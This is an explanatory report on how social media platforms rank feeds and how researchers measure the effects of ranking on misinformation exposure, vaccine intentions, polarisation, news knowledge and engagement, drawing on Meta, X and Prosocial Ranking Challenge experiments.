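Surveys are much weaker on facts that users can't check. Cunningham compares ranking by immediate reactions to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful, bland fruit. Gupta argues that surveys give a fuller picture because users largely answer them outside the immediate reaction to a post. But Bakhshi and colleagues questioned users straight after each video, when few would have had time to find out that it was wrong. Waiting a week would help with stories that had been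 publicly corrected by then, though many users would have forgotten the story or missed the correction.

### Who chose the question?

Cunningham and colleagues say former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. They cite Cunningham's own essay for this, so it may not be independent testimony. According to the essay, platforms commonly try many wordings, compare the answers with internal measures of quality and sensitive content, and keep a question whose answers match, even if it sounds awkward.

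Cunningham says the motive was to reduce certain content without appearing to judge it. In 2020, Facebook told its feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to refer only to what users preferred. A survey question could then justify a demotion the company already wanted to make.

If the claim is true, Facebook's target was its existing measures of misinformation, and it used users' answers as a proxy for them. This could still produce a better feed, because a survey can cover posts that no fact-checker has looked at. But the company couldn't cite users' agreement with its measures as independent support for them, since it would have dropped the question if the answers had disagreed with the measures.

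More recently, Meta has compared survey questions by how well the answers predict whether users return. Bakhshi and colleagues collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each of three questions in 18 countries. Without survey answers, their model correctly predicted whether someone would come back the next day 78% of the time. Adding answers to a "worth your time" question left accuracy at 78.0%, and adding answers about matching interests raised it to 78.2%. Answers about how likely people were to return for more posts like this one raised it to 83%.

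Meta tested a ranking based on the third question for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03% and reported content fell by about 1.4%. Bakhshi and colleagues say that such optimisation can resolve the trade-off between growth and responsibility. The evidence for that is thin, because a false post that pleases its readers attracts few reports. Selecting questions by retention also makes the trade-off harder to see, since a question that improved people's knowledge but didn't predict their return would be rejected at the first stage.

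In both cases the company decides which of the users' answers count. The University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility similarly argues that the public may doubt measures of unreliable content if Facebook defines them, does the measuring without an audit and chooses whether to report the results. For surveys, an auditor would also need to see the questions the company tried and rejected.

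## Why are the effects on other people so hard to measure?

Clicks and survey answers come from the people who saw an item, but an externality is an effect on other people. A platform could miss it even if it logged every click and asked every user a perfect survey question.

Suppose again that a Facebook user reads the Chicago Tribune's headline about a doctor's death after a Covid vaccination, shares it and cancels their own appointment. The headline has affected that user, and through them it can affect at least three other groups. In the table, an ordinary test means giving a random group of users a different ranking and comparing them with the rest.

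| Who | Possible effect | What the logs contain | What an ordinary test detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | Cancels a vaccination | The click and the share | Changes in activity, and in beliefs if the platform asks about them |
| People the reader influences | Hear the story and hesitate too | Reshares and comments, but not conversations at home | Very little, because both groups have friends in the other one |
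| Publishers | Notice the traffic and write more headlines like it | The later headlines, but not the reason for them | Almost nothing, because both groups see work by the same publishers |
| People who don't use Facebook | Catch Covid from the reader, or buy a newspaper that now chases clicks | Nothing | Nothing |

### Counting the harm from vaccine headlines

In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published an estimate in Science of how much Facebook links had lowered Americans' intentions to have a Covid vaccine. They reasoned that a story does widespread harm only if many people see it and it changes the minds of those who do. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes their two experiments, and MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains how they extended the results to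 the whole platform:

1. They showed 8,603 Americans either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and asked about vaccination before and after. One debunked item lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. Another 10,122 people went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared articles.
2. Other participants rated the headlines for surprise, plausibility, political slant and so on. Only one quality consistently predicted a headline's effect, which was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for your health. Once the researchers allowed for this, falsity made no significant difference.
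3. They used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links from early 2021 that people had publicly shared more than 100 times.
4. They combined each link's predicted effect with its number of views.

In simplified form, the calculation is:

Change per user = sum over links of (views × effect per view) / number of users

The estimate for flagged misinformation is easy to check by hand. Flagged links got 8.7 million views, and Facebook had about 233 million American users. At 1.5 points per view, that comes to 8.7 × 1.5 / 233, or about 0.06 points per user. CIDRAP's *Study* gives the researchers' own figure as 0.05 points, compared with 2.28 points for unflagged sceptical stories, which is about 46 times as much.

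The Tribune headline got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. It would have done as much harm as those links if each view had lowered intentions by just 0.24 points.

The total rests on the generous assumptions that a headline glimpsed in a busy feed has the same effect as one shown in a survey, and that the effect lasts. It also counts the tenth sceptical headline a person sees as much as the first, although someone who has already decided against the vaccine can't decide against it again. This last assumption probably inflates the ratio of 46 as well. The average user saw about twelve vaccine links in those three months, but there was only one view of a flagged link for every 27 users, so repetition would mostly have reduced the effect of the unflagged stories.

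Flagged links also had so few views partly because Facebook demoted them. The ratio describes a platform that was already using fact-checkers, so it is no reason to get rid of them. The data also left out photos, videos and text posts, so the researchers call their total a lower bound. But the ratio could be off in either direction, because false claims may be more common in memes than in links to news sites.

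Even a true ratio of 10 instead of 46 would be a serious problem for a target that measures only falsehood. On the published figures, removing every flagged link would have recovered 0.05 of the 2.33 points, about 2% of the estimated harm. A model that learned the fact-checkers' labels perfectly would not have removed the Tribune headline.

Scoring stories by their effect on vaccination intentions instead could penalise a true report of a rare side effect, which might put some people off the vaccine and still leave them better informed. The study measured intentions, not the accuracy of people's beliefs. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gives an example where intentions and accuracy are easier to separate. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The headline didn't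 mention that there were nine ballots, so a researcher could ask its readers how many they thought there were.

Allen also offers a back-of-the-envelope figure of 3 million people who might have had the vaccine if they hadn't seen the sceptical stories. Since 2.3% of 233 million is about 5.4 million, this implies that a little over half of the lost intentions became lost vaccinations. The figure still covers only the people who saw the stories. Estimating the harm to others would mean working out how many of the 3 million caught Covid because they were unvaccinated, whom they infected and how ill those people became, with each step multiplying the estimate by another uncertain number.

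Counting misleading posts is easier, but gives much weaker evidence of harm. Daily Maverick's *With a pinch of salt* (2026) reports on a study of 100 popular nutrition influencers, in which researchers classed 785 of 1,000 posts as misinformation, using a definition that included alarming or moralising framing. They sampled ten posts from each influencer, regardless of how many people had seen them, and didn't test how the posts affected anyone's diet. The calculation for vaccine links needed both the number of people who saw the links and the effect of seeing them.

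### Friends in both groups

Platforms usually test a ranking change by assigning users to it at random, one by one. Suppose that a person's vaccination intention, Y, depends both on their own feed and on their friends':

Y = a + d × T + s × F

A new ranking can affect people directly and through their friends. When a platform assigns the ranking at random, people with and without it have, on average, the same share of friends who have it. The effect through friends therefore cancels out when the platform compares the two groups, and the test measures only the direct effect. A full launch raises that share from zero to 100% for everybody, so its effect is the direct effect plus the effect through friends.

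If d is 0.2 points and s is 0.5 points, the test will show an effect of 0.2, but the effect after launch will be 0.7. Adding users to the test won't close this gap, because it only makes the estimate of d more precise. Cunningham and colleagues note this limit in the long-running tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on their friends or on the people who write posts.

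A platform can measure some of the effects on other people by changing the ranking for whole towns or schools at once, so that most of a user's friends get the same version. It would still learn little about how publishers would react. Suppose a new ranking halves clickbait traffic among 1% of users. A clickbait site loses 0.5% of its traffic, which its editors won't notice. After a full launch it loses half, and its editors have to change what they write or leave the business.

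### What writers learn from the ranking

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research on feeds has focused too much on whether they change the people who view them. Ranking also rewards some messages over others, and as writers learn which ones spread, the messages available to everyone gradually change. If this is right, the mixed results of short experiments on users are compatible with serious long-run damage.

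A small advantage can add up. Suppose that 10% of articles have misleading headlines, and that these get slightly more traffic, so the ratio of misleading to straight headlines grows by 5% a month. Misleading headlines would make up 10.2% of the total after a two-week test and about 26% after two years. By then, users from different test groups would see the same worsened supply of articles.

Writers have an incentive to post about their political opponents. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Twitter in which posts about the opposing side were shared about twice as often as posts about the writer's own side. They add that many publishers say they respond to ranking in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture. The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media, and that looking for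 effects on individual users is a habit left over from the age of broadcasting.

In *Falschinformationen vor US-Zwischenwahl*, an interview in the German newspaper taz, Renée DiResta describes two pressures on influencers. They have to package a post so that the algorithm will distribute it, and distribution depends heavily on the attention the post gets in the first hour. Their followers also push them to take up certain subjects and positions, and they comply for fear of losing their audience.

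In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, a disinformation researcher describes trying to reach people on Instagram. The researcher learned video editing, made memes, bought microphones and gave up evenings to film reactions to the news. The researcher asked AI tools for opening lines, but these were nearly always inaccurate and inflammatory, and the researcher refused to use clickbait. One carefully sourced video got 788 views in more than a week.

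One person's experience can't show why a video failed, but it suggests that the overall quality of what gets published could fall even if no writer lowered their standards, because careful writers might give up sooner than careless ones.

There is decent evidence that writers respond to ranking, but much less that their work becomes less accurate as a result. In El and Zou's experiments, language models that learned from simulated readers became less truthful in some cases and more truthful in others. Publishers can also respond by improving, and NewsGuard says many sites have. A platform that ranked by a good measure of informativeness could benefit from this, and its user-level tests would then understate the improvement.

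### Users who would rather nobody used it

Economists have used real money to measure one externality of social media, though not one caused by false content. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. The standard measure is how much someone would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, both platforms made students better off.

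The result turned negative when the researchers assumed that the other students would leave too. Users were willing to pay to have the platforms deactivated across their campus for four weeks, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* puts the average at $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram.

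These answers are consistent if students are worse off when they're left out. Suppose a student would want $50 to quit TikTok while everyone else stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. For this student, using TikTok along with everyone else is $24 worse than a campus without it, and being the only one to quit is another $50 worse, or $74 in all. The student keeps using the app because one person can only choose between staying and quitting alone, and staying is better.

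The platform's logs would show this student as a loyal user, because retention measures whether people prefer using the platform to being left out, and the student does. A test that removed one student's access at a time would also show that students value the platform.

The experiment covers students and two platforms, and it doesn't show how much of the harm is related to news. People might feel the same pressure to use a perfectly accurate app if all their friends were on it. But the experiment shows that researchers can measure some externalities by asking people about a change that would affect the whole group.

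### Small effects need large samples

Belief accuracy, trust and polarisation don't appear in logs, so researchers have to survey people about them. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. For a plain comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

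n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
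| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

On a yes-or-no question that half the public gets right, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is a change of 1.5 percentage points, equivalent to about 3.5 million of Facebook's 233 million American users. A large platform could survey enough people to detect an effect this small, though it would have to ask nearly 350,000 people in each group if 5% answered. An outside researcher with 500 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more.

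Researchers need fewer participants if they question the same people before and after exposure. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, 17,400 becomes about 3,300. This probably helped Allen, Watts and Rand to detect a 1.5-point effect from a single item. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on Covid vaccination that found no significant effect from a single exposure to true or false information. That is some reason to doubt the 1.5-point estimate, but the experiments may have been unable to detect an effect that small. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reviews mixed results and concludes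 that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions.

Assigning whole towns to a ranking reduces the problem of shared friends but makes the numbers worse, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed per town and ρ is the correlation between two people from the same town. With 1,000 people per town and a ρ of just 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting 0.03 standard deviations would then take about 191 towns in each group.

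### Are the harms exaggerated?

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that public debate greatly overstates how much false content people see and how it affects them. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. But around the 2016 election, untrustworthy sites made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites, and fake news sites made up about 0.1% of their media consumption, including television. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites.

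They also warn that large numbers can mislead without a denominator. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before that election, but made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds. Studies of popular posts also exaggerate the problem. One found that fake news sites got 7.0% of clicks on links publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. The vaccine study used a similar cut-off of 100 shares, so false links may have been an even smaller part of what people saw than the study's figure of 0.3%.

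Budak and colleagues argue persuasively that exposure to outright falsehood is low, at least in the United States and Western Europe, where most of the data come from. They expect more false content elsewhere, and point out that only 13% of the 3.2 million hours Facebook spent in 2020 on finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the United States. But low exposure to falsehood doesn't mean that what people read is harmless. The paper's findings are consistent with those of the vaccine study, which Duncan Watts also co-wrote. People rarely see flagged falsehoods, and most of the estimated damage to vaccination intentions came from stories that such exposure figures leave out.

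The concentration of exposure also matters more for effects on other people than for effects on readers. If 1% of people shift by one standard deviation and nobody else does, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 157,000 people per group. Yet those few could include someone who turns violent, or a group of parents at one school who all refuse a vaccine. Budak and colleagues recognise this and want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content instead of relying on averages.

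In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) followed about 1,400 Americans through the 2020 election campaign and 1,200 through seven months of the pandemic. In each round of questions, they asked participants how true a set of claims was, using true and false claims picked shortly beforehand from stories that were getting a lot of engagement on social media. They also had tracking data from most participants' phones and computers.

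Participants averaged about 0.75 at telling true claims from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. More time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram wasn't associated with a significant decline in this score, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news. Those who reported using YouTube more did very slightly better, but this association didn't appear in the tracking data.

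This is good evidence against a large direct effect on the average user. An earlier study by one of the same researchers, *Social media’s contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019), did find a small harmful effect on beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, mostly among strong partisans, but none on beliefs about the Republican candidate. Effects may therefore vary by subject and audience in ways that a general average would not show.

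The panel studies are weaker evidence on the effects that matter most here. The researchers tested only claims they could classify as true or false. Someone who concluded from the Tribune headline that the vaccine kills healthy people would still have been right that a healthy doctor died two weeks after having it. The studies also relate people's beliefs to their own use of social media. If social media had made newspapers and television worse for everybody, people who spent little time on it would be affected too, and the comparison could show no effect.

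A harm that a study couldn't have detected may not exist. Budak and colleagues think that the total effect of social media on society probably can't be measured, as with television, because nobody can observe the same society without it. They accept that social media could have made news producers more sensational or partisan, but only as a theoretical possibility. This narrower claim should be easier to test. Researchers could randomly sample articles from before and after a major ranking change, have people who don't know the dates check their accuracy, and compare publishers that depended heavily on the platform with publishers that didn't.

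## What happened when the ranking was changed?

Researchers have changed the feeds of thousands of people on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, and surveyed them days, weeks or months later. These experiments covered too few users to affect what publishers write, but random assignment makes the effects on those users fairly clear.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months and left a comparison group on the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. In the results cited earlier from Cunningham and colleagues, the chronological feed cut time on Facebook by 20% and raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70%, with smaller changes on Instagram. If views fell in line with time, Facebook users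 in the chronological group saw about 36% more posts from untrustworthy sources in total (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36). Yet the researchers did not detect a difference between the groups in polarisation, political knowledge or other political attitudes.

The result on untrustworthy sources is disputed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election, while the experiment was still running. They show that these changes, meant to slow false claims of voter fraud, reduced misinformation in the feed. The original paper didn't account for the changes, so readers could easily conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people better than it does.

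An invented example shows how much the emergency changes could affect the comparison. Suppose that untrustworthy sources normally supply 4% of the ranked feed, that the emergency changes cut this to 3%, and that the figure for the chronological feed is 5.1%. The chronological feed's share is then 70% higher than the emergency ranking's, but only about 28% higher than the ordinary ranking's.

The critics also have a reason to want independent studies, because University College Dublin says Meta funded this one and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though according to the paper Meta had no right to approve it before publication. But the emergency changes don't explain why attitudes stayed the same. If anything, they made the two feeds more different, which should have made an effect on attitudes easier to find.

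The same collaboration ran other experiments that demoted like-minded sources, removed political advertisements or removed reshared posts. None detectably changed polarisation. The reshares experiment is the most relevant to informativeness. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from a random group's feeds for three months. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about the news than the comparison group. A platform that measured only exposure to unreliable sources would have counted this change as an improvement.

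### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment could only show what happens when people stop using an algorithm they are used to. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They didn't need X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

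The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the political questions mean a shift in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
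| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Among users who stayed on the chronological feed, 33% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 41% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the difference.

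Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect. More people took part in this half of the experiment, and the estimate for all attitudes combined is precise enough to rule out a change of −0.12. One explanation is that people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm, and Gauthier and colleagues found support for it. People who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists. Afterwards, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

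This could also explain the lack of an effect on attitudes in the 2020 experiment. But the two halves of the X experiment involved different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, though it can't rule out that differences in personality affected them.

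The algorithm also cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%, and raised entertainment accounts' share from 42% to 52%. That fits the drop in news links that Wang and colleagues saw on X later the same year. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking system can change political opinions within two months, but it doesn't show whether X's users became better or worse informed, because the survey didn't test whether their beliefs were correct. Whether an investigation is acceptable is partly a matter of opinion, and either accurate or false posts could have changed people's minds about it.

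Later modelling suggests that a chronological feed may also have effects that surveys of individuals don't detect. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, the simulated debate became less divided into camps with a chronological feed, because users spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed. The simulation showed users only posts from accounts they had reposted before, so it left out much of what a real chronological feed contains.

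### Five alternative rankers

Chronological feeds were not designed to inform people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of rankings with better aims. The organisers invited researchers to submit ideas for better algorithms, chose three with help from a panel of judges, and added two of their own. They then recruited Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. The extension sent each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw the feed.

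The researchers analysed 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to one of the five rankers or to a comparison group with unchanged feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with surveys at the start, just before the presidential election and just before the inauguration.

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
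- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political posts with ones that contradict common ideas about each party, such as a prominent liberal doubting the benefits of immigration.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
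- **Add News** inserted posts from credible news outlets.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more people like their own party than the other one. The researchers measured it by asking how warmly participants felt towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

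| Ranker | Affective polarisation | News knowledge | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | +0.041 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.028 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.019 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.019 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.089 | −0.068* |
| *All five combined* | −0.027* | −0.024 | −0.038* |

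*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

All five rankers reduced polarisation on average, though the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Combined, they narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. That change narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the change in the full polarisation index passes it. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree change to undoing two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. About half of it came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which isn't what most people mean by less division.

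An earlier study on X found a larger effect in much less time. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two parallel ten-day experiments, completed by 1,256 people in all. The researchers used a language model to find posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. In the last seven days of one experiment, the researchers pushed these posts far down the feed, and participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group did. In the last seven days of the other, they moved extra hostile posts up, and participants felt 2.5 degrees colder.

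The two studies' figures aren't quite on the same scale, because Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings towards the other party. But their larger effect makes sense, given that their participants saw much more of the changed feed. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X in the browser every day, and participants averaged 44 minutes. In the Challenge, the average was about eight minutes a day across all three platforms, and the extension didn't work on phones.

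The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that a platform can reduce hostility by demoting hostile posts. Reducing hostility is a different aim from informing people, and the researchers didn't check whether the posts they moved were true or what participants knew afterwards.

### Why didn't more news make people better informed?

Add News is the closest of these experiments to a test of ranking for informativeness. Its designers picked 95 outlets that appear on both NewsGuard's and Ad Fontes Media's lists of reliable sources, and collected the outlets' posts every few hours. They drew a quarter of the posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. For each user, the software compared 50 posts from their recent feeds with the collected news, and queued the news posts on the most similar subjects. The extension inserted these without removing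 anything, and they made up at most 15% of the posts in the user's feed each day.

To test knowledge, the researchers took five political headlines for each survey from the top stories on Google News and changed two or three to make them false. Participants said whether each event had happened in the past month, with "unsure" as an option. The last set included a true headline that Mike Johnson had been re-elected Speaker of the House and a false one that Luigi Mangione had pleaded guilty to murder.

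People in the Add News group did slightly worse than the comparison group, by 0.089 standard deviations. Allowing for the margin of error, the effect ranges from a loss of 0.22 to a gain of 0.04, so a large improvement is very unlikely.

**The test was imprecise.** The standard error implies that the experiment could reliably detect only effects on knowledge of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. The preregistered plan (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) allowed for up to 12,000 people to complete the final survey, but only 3,739 did.

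**People saw very little of the added news.** If the inserted posts took up 15% of eight minutes a day, participants spent a little over a minute a day on them. Participants spent most of their time on Facebook, where the insertions started only on October 21, about a week before the pre-election survey. The software that collected news for Facebook then stopped working around the week of October 29.

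The quiz may have covered the wrong weeks. The paper's supplement contains eleven sets of headlines. The tenth is from late September and the eleventh from late December and early January, so none matches the pre-election survey. If the researchers reused the tenth set for that survey, they asked about events from before October 5, when Add News started, so nobody could have learned about those events from Add News while they were new.

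**The added news may not have been about politics.** Because the software matched news to what people already looked at, someone whose feed was full of basketball would mostly have received basketball news. The quiz covered only politics, so it would have missed anything they learned about basketball.

**Most people may have known the answers already.** The headlines came from the country's biggest political stories during an election campaign and its aftermath, so anyone who followed the news on television or radio would have heard of those stories.

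The small dose seems like the most natural explanation, but if a minute of news a day was too little to teach people anything, it's surprising that it was enough to make them less hostile to the other party. The inserted posts may have pushed quarrels further down the feed, which would reduce hostility even if nobody remembered the news. Or the effect on polarisation may be partly luck, since the researchers tested five rankers on many outcomes. Subject-matching is an explanation that doesn't have this problem, and it would still limit what people learned in a larger experiment. A platform that wants to inform people about public affairs should probably not choose news by its similarity to their usual feed.

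### When following the news did raise knowledge

*Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) reports an experiment that did find a gain. In March 2024, people in France and Germany were asked to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and to turn on notifications. A randomly chosen group followed news accounts, such as France Info or the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, and the rest followed accounts about subjects such as food, films or art. Both groups answered questions before and after, including new ones about events during the two weeks. The analysis covers 3,395 people.

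The news group gained 0.12 more correct answers than the comparison group on a quiz whose final round had seven questions, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. They also got slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, because they believed more of the true stories. They didn't become less likely to believe the false ones.

These are small gains, and the Challenge would probably have missed an effect of this size. But the two experiments also differed in ways that could have made the European one more effective:

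| | Add News | Following news accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop browser only | Participants' usual apps, with notifications |
| Choice of news | Matched to the user's past feed | Everything from two general news accounts |
| Awareness | Posts appeared without the user asking for them | Users agreed to follow the accounts |
| Quiz | Five national headlines | Seven questions, four on events in the two weeks |

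Notifications may have mattered most. People who followed both accounts and turned on notifications gained 0.21 correct answers, while those who followed the accounts without notifications showed no significant improvement. The researchers didn't assign notifications at random, so the difference may exist only because keener people turned them on. But if notifications were responsible, most of the learning didn't come from the feed, and the result is weak evidence of what a ranking system could achieve by itself.

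The news group learned something but didn't feel any better informed than the comparison group (the estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations). A platform that judged the change only by asking users how informed they felt would have seen no benefit. This result is the reverse of the usual worry that social media leaves people feeling informed without teaching them anything.

Other evidence on news and knowledge is mixed. Altay and colleagues note that earlier field experiments encouraging people to read more news found little or no effect on outcomes such as knowledge and polarisation. However, several studies have found that people who leave Facebook for a while know less about current affairs afterwards, which is consistent with the experiment on reshares. Taking news away for weeks or months seems to reduce knowledge more reliably than adding a little news increases it. This is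 plausible if most people already see the main stories in their feed, because an extra report on the same event would add less than the first.

### Worse experiences

People in the Add News group also reported worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers asked whether participants had, in the last two weeks, learned something useful, made a meaningful connection with others, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. They combined the answers into one index, which fell by 0.068 standard deviations.

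Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news upsets people, and that the rankers may have replaced political posts that users valued. The second explanation may work for Challenging Stereotypes, which had a similar effect, but probably not for Add News, which didn't delete anything. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team never refined the rankers with test users, which a platform would do. A better-designed version might therefore annoy people less.

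The index also mixes the quality of a feed with how pleasant its contents are. An accurate report of a massacre could affect a reader negatively, and the reader might reasonably tick "bad for the world" as well. Published results for each question would help separate the two. If Add News users had simply seen more distressing events, that might be an acceptable result of informing them, but if fewer had learned anything useful, the ranker would have failed at its main purpose.

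### What does quality cost a platform?

A platform might accept a slightly less pleasant feed, but it's unlikely to accept a large and lasting loss of users. The Challenge's paper is subtitled "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement", but for two of the three platforms, the results on time spent are less reassuring than the subtitle suggests.

| Platform | Change in minutes per day | Approximate change |
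|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 | −7% |
| Reddit | −0.20 | −11% |
| X | +0.32 | +11% |
| All three | −0.19 | −2% |

The first three changes are statistically significant, and the last is borderline. A 7% loss would be enormous for Facebook, where engineers pay attention to changes of half a per cent, and any time users moved to X would not offset that loss for Meta. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed. The effect on X also varied by ranker. Diverse Approval cut time there by about 17%, while the other four rankers seemed to raise it.

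Still, the gain on X matters for the argument about business. If an outside team with no access to X's data could make its feed less polarising and keep users on it for longer, X's ranking wasn't already the best possible for engagement. Some improvements may therefore be possible without reducing engagement. For Add News in particular, the estimated change in total time on the three platforms was only −0.03 minutes a day, though the uncertainty is about 4% of total time in either direction.

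Piccardi and colleagues likewise report no significant effect on engagement from demoting hostile posts. But participants shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. These rates are 38% and 16% lower, but the study was too small to tell whether the differences were due to chance. A platform therefore can't conclude from it that demoting hostile posts wouldn't reduce engagement.

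The companies' own tests have far more users and run for longer. Demoting tabloid-style videos reduced watch time on YouTube at first but was beneficial by three months. Facebook's quality terms still reduced activity after a month but were beneficial by two years. Most staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe thought that many kinds of quality term raise long-run retention.

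Whether a company sees the benefit depends on how long it measures the results. Suppose that a quality term lowers activity by 0.5% for eight weeks and raises it by 0.2% after that. The platform would need another 20 weeks to make up for the early loss. A two-week launch test would therefore show a clear loss, and the cumulative results would show a small loss after six months and a gain after a year.

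The Challenge lasted six months, which its authors think was long enough for users to adjust. YouTube's three-month recovery supports that view, but it is unclear whether the benefit in Facebook's experiment took six months or nearly two years to appear. The decline on Facebook in the Challenge might therefore have reversed later, or it might have grown, since users reported worse experiences.

Companies care about more than time spent. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms also use quality terms to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, and sometimes for ethical reasons. A quality term that slightly reduces activity could still be good for business if it keeps advertisers from leaving, but none of these experiments measured revenue.

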